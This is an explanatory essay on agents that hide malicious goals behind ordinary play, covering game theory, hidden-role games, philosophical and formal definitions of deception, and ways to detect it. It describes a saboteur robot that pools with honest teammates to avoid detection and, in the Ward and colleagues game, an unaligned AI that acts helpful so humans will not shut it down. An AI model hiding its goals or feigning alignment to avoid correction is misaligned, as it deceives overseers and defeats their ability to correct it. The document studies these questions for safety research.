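# Deception by agents that hide malicious goals behind ordinary cooperative or competitive play

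## Games, goals and agents that learn

An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a robot, trading software, or a language model with access to tools. When agents cooperate or compete, each can usually see what the others do but cannot see what they want. An agent that means harm can therefore behave like a teammate or an ordinary rival and rely on the others to assume that it is one.

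Suppose three robots stack crates in a warehouse, and the operator gives each the same reward for every finished stack. They all drop a crate now and then because floors are uneven and grippers slip. One robot is secretly trying to make the job fail, so it lifts, carries and stacks like its teammates but occasionally drops a crate on purpose. To its teammates, this looks like the accidental drops they have seen many times before. The robot's declared goal, the one the others expect from its place on the team, is to finish the stacks. Its hidden goal is the one it actually pursues, and that goal is malicious because it treats damage to the team as a success in itself.

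The case raises three questions. Can a saboteur of this kind succeed, and what does it give up by helping its teammates most of the time? Which of their beliefs does it exploit? And is this deception in the same sense as when people deceive, given that the robot may never have said anything untrue?

These questions have become more pressing as agents learn their own behaviour. In the University of New Haven doctoral dissertation *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Piazza (2026) warns that where resources are scarce or agents compete, learning can produce strategies that look cooperative but serve "misaligned or malicious goals". Some of this deception emerges unplanned, because agents have mismatched objectives or see too little of their situation. In other cases, an agent pursues deception for its own advantage. Earlier experiments had produced agents that learned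 to deceive, but in Piazza's view the field still lacked a comprehensive framework for describing them.

### Players, payoffs and policies

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each combination of actions is for each player. A policy is the rule by which a player chooses an action in each situation. It may specify a single action or give a probability for each of several. Machine-learning researchers usually write "reward" for payoff, and game theorists write "strategy" for policy.

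How the players' payoffs relate to one another decides what sort of game it is. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, give a small example of each sort. In their cooperative game two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and nothing if they do not. Rock-paper-scissors is competitive: the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and the sum is always zero. Between these lie mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs (row player first):

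| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Row player defects | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

The row player does better by defecting whatever the column player does, getting 0 instead of −1 if the column player cooperates and −3 instead of −5 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get −3 each, although both would get −1 if they cooperated.

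In *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of agents that can reward one another, Chelărescu (2021) considers mixed-motive games more open to deception than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones, and notes that they allow coalitions and betrayals. The comparison is plausible because players with identical payoffs gain nothing by misleading each other, and a player in a two-person zero-sum game has no reason to believe anything the opponent volunteers. When interests partly overlap, a player can have good reason to believe a promise that the other player would gain by breaking.

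The crate robots fit none of these classes neatly. Two of them act as if they were in a cooperative game. The saboteur is in a competitive game against those two, and only it knows this. The operator's reward is public, but the saboteur pursues a different, private payoff.

### Types and beliefs

Elementary game theory assumes that all players know each other's payoffs. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi found a way to drop that assumption. Harsanyi gave each player a type, meaning the private facts about that player, including its payoffs. In the resulting Bayesian game, chance first draws a type for every player from a known probability distribution. Each player then learns its own type and no one else's, and chooses its actions knowing only how likely the others' types are. The probability that a player gives to a type before it has seen any evidence is its prior; the probability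 afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / P(a)

Here θ is the other player's type, a is the action just observed, and P(a) is the probability of that action across all types.

Suppose a buyer thinks that one seller in ten is dishonest. Honest sellers deliver late one time in ten, and dishonest ones half the time. A late parcel raises the buyer's estimate that the seller is dishonest from 10% to about 36% (0.05 divided by 0.14), and a punctual one lowers it to about 6%. If a dishonest seller deliberately delivers late exactly as often as an honest one, every delivery record is equally likely from either type, so the buyer's estimate stays at 10% however many parcels arrive.

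Game theorists use the term pooling when different types of agent act alike, so that an observer cannot infer an agent's type from its actions. The term comes from the study of signalling games, in which a sender who knows its own type acts first and a receiver who does not know it responds. If each type chooses a different action, the types separate and the receiver learns which type the sender is. A manufacturer's warranty can separate types in this way because it costs makers of sound goods little and makers of bad goods a great deal. Pooling lasts only while the imitating type gains more than it loses by imitating.

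A standard example shows how much an agent may give up to hide its type. A newcomer has entered a market that one established firm used to monopolize. The firm is either sane, and prefers profit to fighting, or crazy, and always starts a price war. Say that a sane firm earns 4 per period when it shares the market, 1 during a price war and 10 as a monopolist. Over two periods it earns 8 by sharing, or 11 by fighting in the first period if the newcomer then leaves. Suppose the newcomer puts the chance of a crazy firm at 40%, and would gain 3 by staying on against a sane firm and lose 5 against a crazy one. If a sane firm would fight too, the newcomer learns nothing from the price war. It still expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2 from staying, so it leaves. The sane firm therefore fights, giving up 3 now to gain 6 later. Here a mild player passes for a fierce one. The crate saboteur is a fierce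 player passing for a mild one, and it gives up a chance to do damage each time it stacks a crate properly.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models a team that works for a shared reward but may contain hidden adversaries. At the start of each run, every agent receives a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversary, which stays fixed until the run ends. An adversary's actions replace the ones a cooperative agent would have taken. The other agents see only part of the situation and don't know their teammates' types, so they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule at every step and trust or guard according to what they have seen so far. Most earlier methods trained agents to guard against every teammate at all times, which tends to make them too cautious to cooperate well. Li and colleagues prove that in the long run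 their approach does at least as well against a worst-case adversary, because beliefs converge on the true types.

That last step works only if the types behave differently enough for an observer to tell them apart, which a pooling adversary tries to prevent. The model also assigns the same type to an agent under hostile control and one with broken hardware, so it can't be used to determine whether anyone meant the crate to fall. This doesn't matter to a team that only wants to protect its reward.

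Harsanyi's original games did not include the passage of time. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) adds it by combining types with games that move from state to state. The paper treats a type as a "programme" that governs a player's behaviour. On that reading, an observer has to reconstruct a hidden goal from a sequence of moves.

### Learning in company

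Most of the agents in this research learn their policies instead of receiving them from a programmer. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with more or less random actions, receives a reward after each, and shifts its policy towards whatever brings the most reward over a whole run. When several agents learn together, they all act at once, their combined actions change the environment, and each gets its own observation and reward before the cycle repeats. In Albrecht and colleagues' running example, robots of different skill levels collect items on a grid, and can collect a heavy item only if their combined levels are high enough.

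Such learners know far less than the players of classical game theory. They typically start without knowing each other's reward functions, or even their own, and find out about rewards only by receiving them. They are therefore normally uncertain about goals, but nothing leads them to consider that a teammate might want the team to lose unless a designer builds in something like the types used by Li and colleagues, or training includes hostile partners.

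A shared reward also makes a teammate's contribution hard to see. Albrecht and colleagues describe three robots that all try to collect an item at once. Two of them succeed together, the third is too weak to help, and all three receive a reward of 1. None of them can tell from the reward alone who earned it. Similarly, if one robot drops a crate, every member of the team receives the same penalty, which doesn't show who dropped it. Individual rewards would not remove the difficulty, since each robot would still have to work out whose actions had caused its own gain or loss.

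Many teams learn through self-play, which can mean that all agents use the same learning algorithm or that a single policy trains against copies of itself. In a cooperative task, the copies share a goal, so the agent never meets a partner with a different one. Chelărescu points out that policies from self-play may coordinate perfectly with each other and badly with strangers, and that self-play could prepare an agent for a deceiver only if it recreated the deceiver. The same review cites an attack on a trained team in the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers manipulated what one team member observed, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. A team can evidently depend that heavily on a single member. However, the attackers left the agent's goal unchanged, and a team that loses every match has clear evidence that something is wrong.

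Learning agents can also communicate, usually through messages treated as an extra part of an action. A message changes nothing in the environment, but other agents receive it and have to learn by trial what it means. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, build on earlier findings that non-cooperative agents with access to a team's channel learn to send messages that sabotage the team, particularly when the agents depend on finite resources. In their remedy, an agent checks whether a sender has been behaving cooperatively before accepting its message. The check draws on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. It should stop a sender whose actions show that it is not cooperating, but any filter of this kind will have more difficulty with a sender that keeps to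 ordinary play, meaning actions that an agent with the declared goal might well have taken.

Language-model agents face the same situations but are set up differently. Developers train the model on a large amount of text, and a user or experimenter then gives it a role and a goal in words. Software describes the situation to the model, reads its written reply and carries out the action the reply names. These agents do not have to invent a language, and they have already learned from much of what people have written about teamwork, rivalry and betrayal. A single sentence of instructions that the other agents never see can be enough to give one of them a hidden goal.

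### Hidden-role games

Researchers often use party games to study hidden goals under controlled conditions. In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, define these more generally as games in which chance divides the players into two teams, and whatever one team gains the other loses. The smaller team usually consists of the saboteurs, who know everyone's allegiance, while the majority does not. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, the mafiosi confer in private each night and eliminate a villager, and each day all the players vote to eliminate a suspect. In Avalon, groups of players go on missions until one side has won three. In the video game Among Us, crewmates complete tasks around a map while impostors kill them and try to avoid being voted out.

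In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, some players hide their goals, whereas in bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, players hide their dice but everyone knows what they want. *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of 22 games for testing language-model agents, puts these in separate families, with six hidden-role games and four bluffing games.

Carminati and Zhang's team also worked out the best way to play. They assume that the loyal majority chooses its strategy first and that the saboteurs know it. Otherwise, loyal players could agree on a passphrase unknown to the saboteurs, send it in the first round, and identify everyone at once. A saboteur who knows the strategy can pretend to be loyal, but where players report to a trusted mediator, any message that no loyal player could have sent exposes the saboteur immediately. The team applies the same framework to computer networks in which an attacker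 controls some of the nodes, and to a chess experiment in which a player takes suggestions from two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose.

Social deduction games appeal to experimenters mainly because the experimenters know which players are deceivers. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing Avalon, points out that known roles let researchers measure exactly how often players detect a deceiver. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns Among Us into a text game so that agents describe their movements and suspicions in words, leaving a record that researchers can analyse line by line. Counting wins is a cruder measure. As *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) notes, the final outcome may not show whether a player's decisions were good. A clumsy impostor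 can win because the crew was careless.

Results from these games need care when applied to other settings. Werewolf players know that there are werewolves, and normally how many. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) examines Bayesian Belief Manipulation, a method for deceiving opponents in hidden-role games, and finds it highly valid inside the game but almost useless outside. The method requires separate, observable actions, a stable set of players with identifiable roles, and opponents who use Bayes' rule to work out who holds which role. The crate robots nearly meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because nothing has led them to assign any probability to sabotage.

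## What makes hiding a goal deception

The saboteur among the crate robots may have deceived its teammates even though it has sent them no messages and so has not lied to them. Philosophers define lying and deceiving differently, and many of their examples of deception involve no words.

### Lying and deceiving

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives traditional definitions of both. To lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A lie need not succeed, or even be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is staying with cousins, but the comrade is actually in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied, even though his interrogators now have a true belief about where to look. A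 lie does require a statement, in words or in another conventional code such as Morse, so a civilian who wears a police uniform is not lying by doing so.

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An attempt that produces no false belief is therefore not deception. Deception can use almost any means, including actions and true statements. In Kant's example, a person packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In another example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went out with him last night.

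Philosophers disagree about how much of this definition to keep. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued that making people lose a true belief, or keeping them from acquiring one, can also be deception, even if the target forms no false belief. An example is hiding part of a newspaper so that someone never learns of an earthquake. They called this negative deception. Mahon objects that it leaves a person ignorant, not mistaken. Someone can be ignorant of Estonia's capital without believing that it is Riga.

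Philosophers also disagree about how a deceiver must affect the target's belief. Thomas Carson's 2010 definition covers sustaining an old false belief as well as creating a new one. Under Chisholm and Feehan's test, a deceiver sustains a belief if the target would have given it up but for what the deceiver did. Mahon adds that the deceiver must work through evidence, so writing a book that convinces someone there are vampires in England counts as deception, but drugging him until he believes it does not. Chisholm and Feehan also count omissions, such as leaving a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected.

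Chisholm and Feehan would not require deception to be intentional. For example, Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan would say that she has deceived him. Carson and many others say that she has only misled him, and reserve "deceive" for misleading someone on purpose.

Finally, the deceiver must not share the belief. Carson's strict version requires the deceiver to know or believe that it is false, while the looser version requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. For example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her only under the looser version.

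Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes Chisholm and Feehan's full list of ways to deceive as a taxonomy that doesn't define deception. Sarkadi's definition still requires intent, but adds that the deceiver has an ulterior goal that the false belief will help it reach. This fits the warehouse example, because the saboteur cares about its teammates' opinion of it only as a way to keep dropping crates.

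### Hiding the real and showing the false

Suppose an engineer joins a firm to steal its designs. If a colleague asks why she came and she says she only wanted to build engines, she lies. If she says truthfully that she has admired the firm since university, she misleads him without lying. Staying late to work on her drawings gives the same impression without words. When she deletes the record of the files she copied, she conceals evidence he might have found. On most days, though, nobody asks why she came and she doesn't mention her goal.

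Her silence is the hardest of these to classify. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, as quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use tools, applies a similar rule to separate honest reports from deceptive ones. An omission counts as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact mattered, and leaving it out gives the user a false understanding of what happened. By that rule, the engineer conceals the copying when she hands in a progress report that omits it.

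Her deleted record and her late nights illustrate the two sides of an old distinction. In an essay of 1625, Francis Bacon separated dissimulation, or hiding what one is, from simulation, or pretending to be what one is not. Later writers on military deception spoke of hiding the real and showing the false. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) draws a similar distinction mathematically. An observer watches an agent move, estimates which of several goals it is heading for, and can intervene to make its journey harder. An agent using ambiguity keeps the estimate so spread out across the goals that no available intervention would be expected to hinder it much. An agent using exaggeration draws the observer towards the wrong goal, so that the observer intervenes in the wrong place.

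Ambiguity alone does not fit the traditional definition of deception well, because an observer who thinks two goals are equally likely is uncertain but not mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. But the difference between hiding a goal and deceiving people about it shrinks once there is a declared goal. If an engineer is secretly a thief and nothing points to her real purpose, her colleagues take her for an ordinary employee, because that is what coworkers normally are. In such a setting, hiding the real goal is usually enough to deceive, because the role itself suggests the false one.

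### When the false belief is about a goal

The traditional definition does not limit what the false belief may be about, and people often deceive one another about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crime boss who suspects a henchman of being an informant and tells him that the organization has no informants. The boss wants the henchman to think that the boss believes this, and so to feel safe, but doesn't expect the henchman to believe it. In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968, whose main deception offences lasted until 2007, covered deception "by words or conduct", including about what a person presently intended.

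Research on deception by language models has focused mostly on what the models say. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy built on the philosophical literature, distinguishes three ways for a model to deceive about its objectives. It can claim to be aligned while pursuing something else, conceal that its goals diverge, or frame its objectives in a way that obscures their priority. According to the paper, existing benchmarks overwhelmingly test for fabrication, which here means falsely claiming to be aligned.

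The saboteur meets most of the conditions for deception even though it makes no claim. It wants the job to fail, so any belief that it wants the stacks finished is false, and the saboteur does not share that belief. It gives its teammates evidence for the belief whenever it stacks a crate properly, and it does so to stay on the team. But it is doubtful that its teammates hold the belief at all, because they have never considered that the saboteur might want the job to fail.

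People rely on many things they have never put into words. A commuter who crosses the same bridge every morning does not think "this bridge will hold", but if it collapsed we would say she had wrongly taken it to be safe. It seems reasonable to treat a teammate's goal in the same way. This preserves Mahon's distinction between ignorance and error, because mere ignorance does not lead people to act on a false belief. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is will not book a flight to Riga to see it. A robot that leaves its own crates within the saboteur's reach acts as if the saboteur were a cooperative teammate, which suggests error rather than mere ignorance.

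The more a target takes for granted, the less the deceiver has to do, and the harder it is to say that it is responsible for the target's false belief or has deceived anyone. Suppose the robot's teammates would never suspect sabotage, however many crates fell. Then its careful stacking makes no difference to what they believe, and Chisholm and Feehan's "but for" test fails. Chisholm and Feehan could still call this deception by omission, but on Carson's definition the robot is only taking advantage of a mistake that it neither caused nor sustains.

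In practice, few targets are that closed. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) models a target with limited attention, which decides which of its sensors to consult at each moment. Its opponent chooses actions that exploit the target's resulting beliefs. Because the target could in principle have consulted other sensors, the opponent's conduct can affect what the target continues to believe, and the "but for" test can be met.

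### Reading belief and intention from decisions

All these conditions refer to mental states. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) replace these with facts about what players do and what they would have done in other circumstances. They start from Carson's looser definition, in which the deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe.

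A structural causal game is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Chance variables represent facts about the environment, decision variables the players' choices, and utility variables their payoffs. A solid arrow means one variable depends on another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the player observes before choosing. The model fixes the probabilities of every variable except the decisions, whose probabilities come from the players' policies.

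Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. The target sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, and then attacks or holds back. The signaller gets 2 if the target holds back, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

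An equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player gains by changing alone. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but if it retreated it would be attacked and get 1. When the target sees a defence, it expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking. Now suppose the signaller is weak.

On this account, a player believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. To check whether the target believes that the signaller is strong, Ward and colleagues add an arrow to the diagram so that the target can observe the signaller's strength. The target would then spare a strong signaller, as it does now, and attack a weak one. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

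A player intends an effect if it chose its action in order to get that effect, and so would have chosen differently if the effect had been guaranteed anyway. For example, if the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat, because it would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.

The last condition is that the signaller does not believe it is strong. It meets this condition under the behavioural test because it defends whether it is strong or weak, so its decision does not depend on its strength. All the conditions hold, so the signaller has deceived the target about its strength.

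The definition excludes honest errors. A submarine that truthfully reports a minefield's position does not deceive if noise garbles the message, because it did not intend the resulting false belief. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time does not deceive by making a bad call that they believe is right.

An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), describes a game with much the same structure as the war game, except that the hidden information is a goal rather than strength. An AI system is either aligned with a human's preferences or unaligned, with equal probability. The system gets 1 for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, refusing if not) and loses 1 otherwise. It also gets 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned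 system or leaving an aligned one running, and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down. An unaligned system earns 9 by helping, whereas it would be shut down and earn −9 if it openly refused.

The 2022 paper defined only an incentive to deceive and did not mention belief or intention. Its definition therefore covered more cases, including a system that reports a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for a human to follow, although the system is rewarded for accuracy and gains nothing from the confusion. The unaligned system still counts as deceptive under the stricter 2023 conditions. If the human had to leave it running, it would refuse to help and earn 11, so it helps in order to stay on. The human acts as though the system were aligned and would shut it down on learning otherwise, so the system deceives the human about its goal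 through helpful behaviour alone.

The same game shows a weakness in inferring belief from behaviour. Because both types of system behave the same way, the human still puts the chance of alignment at one half, and shutting the system down has the same expected payoff as leaving it on, zero. It is odd to say that the human believes the system is aligned just because they left it running. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that measuring belief in degrees may be more precise than treating it as all or nothing, and that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions at all.

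The conditions also require the target to hold a false belief. Ward and colleagues explain this as the target being caused to hold it, but no condition requires the agent to have caused it. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts the price of umbrellas to get a customer to buy one. The customer wrongly expects rain because of a bad forecast, and the shopkeeper has no view about the weather. He intends the purchase, her belief is false, and he doesn't share it, so under the definition as written he has deceived her about the rain. This gap matters for hidden goals because a target that has never considered an agent's goal is in a similar position to the customer. Chisholm and Feehan's "but for" test would close the gap.

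One advantage of the definition is that a computer can apply it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote a program that checks every possible draw of the chance variables and reports deception if all the conditions hold in any of them. A learning agent in the war game learned to pretend to be strong when trained without this check, but learned the best honest policy when the check ran during training. Checking every case is easy in a game with two types but may be infeasible in a realistic one.

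### Scoring the effect on the target

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, begin from the other end, with what happens to the target. Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features, and Luca decides whether to book a showing. Sam cannot mention everything, and may mislead with truths or help with a statement that is strictly false, so counting false statements would be a poor guide. Abdulhai and colleagues measure Luca's regret instead:

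regret = Luca's expected reward acting on prior beliefs − Luca's expected reward acting on beliefs after hearing Sam

Suppose Luca would otherwise have stayed at home, with a reward of 0, but what Sam says leads Luca to waste an afternoon, with a reward of −2. The regret is then 2. Sam was deceptive if the regret is positive, neutral if it is zero, and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can measure how well things turn out for Luca, how accurate Luca's beliefs are, or both.

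As a test of whether this matches ordinary judgement, 50 people rated the deceptiveness of conversations from a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. A weighted mix of belief regret and outcome regret, with weights learned by regression, correlated with the ratings at 0.70 for the house sale, 0.37 for nutrition and 0.48 for small talk. Belief regret alone reached 0.67, 0.25 and 0.37, and outcome regret alone 0.34, 0.17 and 0.26. People seem to judge deception more by its effect on beliefs than on outcomes, which favours the philosophers' focus on false belief. The weaker correlations for nutrition and small talk suggest that their judgements also depend on something else.

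Regret takes no account of intention, so a nutritionist who sincerely passes on harmful advice scores as deceptive. Intention is therefore an obvious candidate for an added condition. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) deliberately accepts that kind of result. It defines deception by signals that produce false beliefs and lead the receiver to act in ways that benefit the AI system, whatever the system's mental states. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether a model repeats a falsehood because its training made those words likely or chooses it because it will mislead. The listener ends up equally wrong in both cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) disagrees with the survey, arguing that an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead. How far machines meet an intention condition is a separate question.

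The baseline is the more serious problem for hidden goals. Regret compares the target before and after the interaction, and a saboteur that keeps to ordinary play may leave its teammates' beliefs unchanged. If they gave sabotage a 1% chance at the start and still do at the end, belief regret is zero. Outcome regret can be negative. If the definition were extended from messages to work, a saboteur that stacks 45 crates and deliberately drops five would count as an altruist, because the team finishes more stacks than it would have without the saboteur.

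Other baselines do better. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of regret that recorded only how far the listener's beliefs moved, and found that it did not distinguish correcting a listener from misleading one. The paper proposed belief misalignment, the distance between the listener's beliefs after the conversation and the truth, which matched human judgements more closely than the other measures tested. By that standard the teammates' unchanged 1% is a large error. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) compares the target's choice with that of a more sophisticated player who could infer the deception. Such a team would replace the saboteur, so the regret is whatever the actual team loses by keeping it. Both measures count a false belief that was there from the start, but they don't show who is responsible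 for it.

### Bluffs, feints and spies

The definitions agree on simple cases and part company where the deceiver is useful:

| Case | The false belief is about | Carson | Ward and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues, outcome regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poker bluff makes a better hand fold | the cards | deception | deception | deception |
| A feint sends a defender the wrong way | the next move | deception | deception | deception |
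| A spy does the cover job perfectly | the goal | deception | deception | none while the employer gains |
| An agent's harmful aim never affects its actions | a wish | none | none | none |

Under Ward and colleagues' test, a player can count as believing a bluff while strongly suspecting it. Suppose the pot holds 100 and the bluffer bets another 100. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200, which is worth doing only if the chance of a bluff is above one third. An opponent who puts it at 30% folds. By the test, this player believes that the hand is strong, because they acted as someone certain of it would. Most people would say only that the player was unsure and folded because the odds were poor. Either way, the opponent knows the bluffer's goal.

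A footballer who drops a shoulder to the left and runs right likewise hides a plan and shows a false one, even though the defender knows the attacker's goal. The defender may react too fast to form any thought. A definition based on behaviour still covers the feint, because the defender moves as if the run were going left, and the attacker would not have feinted if sure that the defender would move that way anyway.

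Of the four, the spy is most like the saboteur. An example is an accountant planted in a ministry who has not yet passed on any documents. Every ledger is correct, and the ministry is better off for having hired them. Under both Carson's definition and that of Ward and colleagues, the accountant is a deceiver, provided that the good work serves to keep the ministry's trust. If the spy enjoys accounting and would do it just as well with the job guaranteed, the ledgers are not part of the deception, which consists of whatever else the spy did to get and keep the job. A measure based on outcome regret detects nothing until the accountant passes on documents, when the harm has already begun.

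As an example of the last row, imagine a clerk who would love to see the ministry ruined but has never acted on this wish and never would, even with the chance and no risk of discovery. The clerk's colleagues are wrong about the wish, but the clerk does nothing to keep them wrong and would behave the same way if their trust were guaranteed. Only Chisholm and Feehan's broad category of letting a false belief stand could include this case. If an agent is something that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, it is also doubtful whether an aim that affects no choice in any circumstances is a goal at all. A sleeper who waits for an opportunity looks the same from outside, but the sleeper's goal would change what they do when the opportunity comes.

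### Consent and its limits

Poker players agree to a game in which others will bluff them, so one might conclude that a bluff deceives nobody. Philosophers have come closest to this view when writing about lying. Carson holds that lying requires warranting a statement, or in effect promising that it is true, and that some contexts cancel the promise. A negotiator who says "That is the highest I can go" may be in such a context. Jennifer Saul similarly holds that people lie only when they believe such a warrant applies. Roy Sorensen disagrees and counts the negotiator's false statement as a bald-faced lie, one that isn't meant to fool anybody.

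None of this settles whether an act is deception, because the definition of deception doesn't include a warrant that could be cancelled. An act doesn't deceive anyone unless it leaves someone with a false belief. Saul discusses citizens of a totalitarian state who recite slogans that neither they nor their listeners believe, so the listeners are not deceived. But poker players know only that some bets are bluffs, not which ones, so a successful bluff still leaves someone wrong about the cards. That player has been deceived, even though they consented to the game and so have no grievance.

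Players who accept bluffing do not thereby accept every kind of deception. Suppose two people at a poker table have secretly agreed to split their winnings. Each of their bets is legal and could have come from an honest player with the same cards. The other players accepted that they might misjudge a hand, but not that one rival might be playing for another. A player who loses to the pair can therefore object to the secret agreement without objecting to bluffing.

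In hidden-role games, players consent to hidden goals. Everyone who plays Werewolf accepts that some players are secretly working against the village. But they accept this only for the roles the game assigns. A villager who has taken money from an outsider to make the village lose is cheating, even if each of their votes could have come from a confused villager. In the warehouse, nobody had agreed to hidden goals, and the operator who assigned three robots to a job expected all of them to do it.

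## Malicious, selfish and competitive goals

A robot that drops crates on purpose may be malicious and want its two teammates to do badly. It may also be selfish, saving wear on its own gripper without caring what happens to the stacks, or competitive, trying to finish above the others in a ranking. Each of these is a hidden goal if the operator expects teamwork, and each can lead to the same broken crates. A selfish or competitive robot would not need to drop crates if it could get what it wanted without harming anyone, but a malicious robot wants the harm itself.

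### A weight on the other player's payoff

Economists place such goals on a single scale by adding a share of the other player's payoff to the player's own:

U = own payoff + w × other player's payoff

The player tries to maximize U, and w is the weight it puts on the other player's payoff. A helper has a positive weight and will give something up so that the other player gains. A selfish agent has a weight of zero, so the other player's payoff makes no difference to it. A spiteful agent has a negative weight and counts the other player's loss as a gain. At a weight of −0.5, it would pay up to 50 cents to make the other player lose a dollar.

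*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) uses a version of this formula to explain why people in laboratory games often turn down money. Each player's weight lies between −1 and 1 and is private, but everyone knows the distribution of weights in the population, so the weight is a type in Harsanyi's sense. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. A responder offered $3, with $7 going to the proposer, gains by refusing only if 3 + 7w is below zero, so w must be below about −0.43.

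Real responders often refuse ungenerous offers, but Levine found that fixed weights could not account for the results. Proposers come from the same population as responders, and if they were as spiteful as the refusals imply, they would have demanded substantially more than they did. Levine therefore let each player's weight depend partly on how spiteful the other player seems. In this version, a person who refuses $3 may be retaliating against a greedy proposer, without any general wish to see strangers lose.

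In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton likewise count vengefulness and hostility to a particular group as spite, alongside a general wish to harm. They require the motive to be intrinsic, which excludes much harmful behaviour. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham model bidders who weigh their own profit against their competitors' losses, either from inherent spite or because a weakened competitor means more business later. A bidder with the second motive is selfish once the later business is counted in its own payoff, and would leave the competitor alone if that business were guaranteed. A goal is malicious only if the agent still puts a negative weight on others' payoffs after all its own gains, present and future, are counted in its own payoff.

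Competitive goals are hard to classify on this scale. A runner who cares only about finishing ahead puts a weight of −1 on a rival's result, because a second lost by the rival is worth as much as a second gained. This meets the definition of malice, but the runners aren't deceived, because they all expect it of one another. Whether a goal involves deception depends on how the agent's weight compares with the weight others expect from its role, which is why −1 is normal for a runner but would be alarming in a surgeon.

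### Games in which spite changes nothing

In a two-player zero-sum game, the other player's payoff is always the negative of one's own. Substituting this into the formula gives

U = own payoff − w × own payoff = (1 − w) × own payoff

As long as w is below 1, the multiplier is positive and the player ranks every outcome as a selfish player would. In rock-paper-scissors, the totals are:

| Result | Selfish, w = 0 | Spiteful, w = −1 | Mildly helpful, w = 0.5 |
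|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

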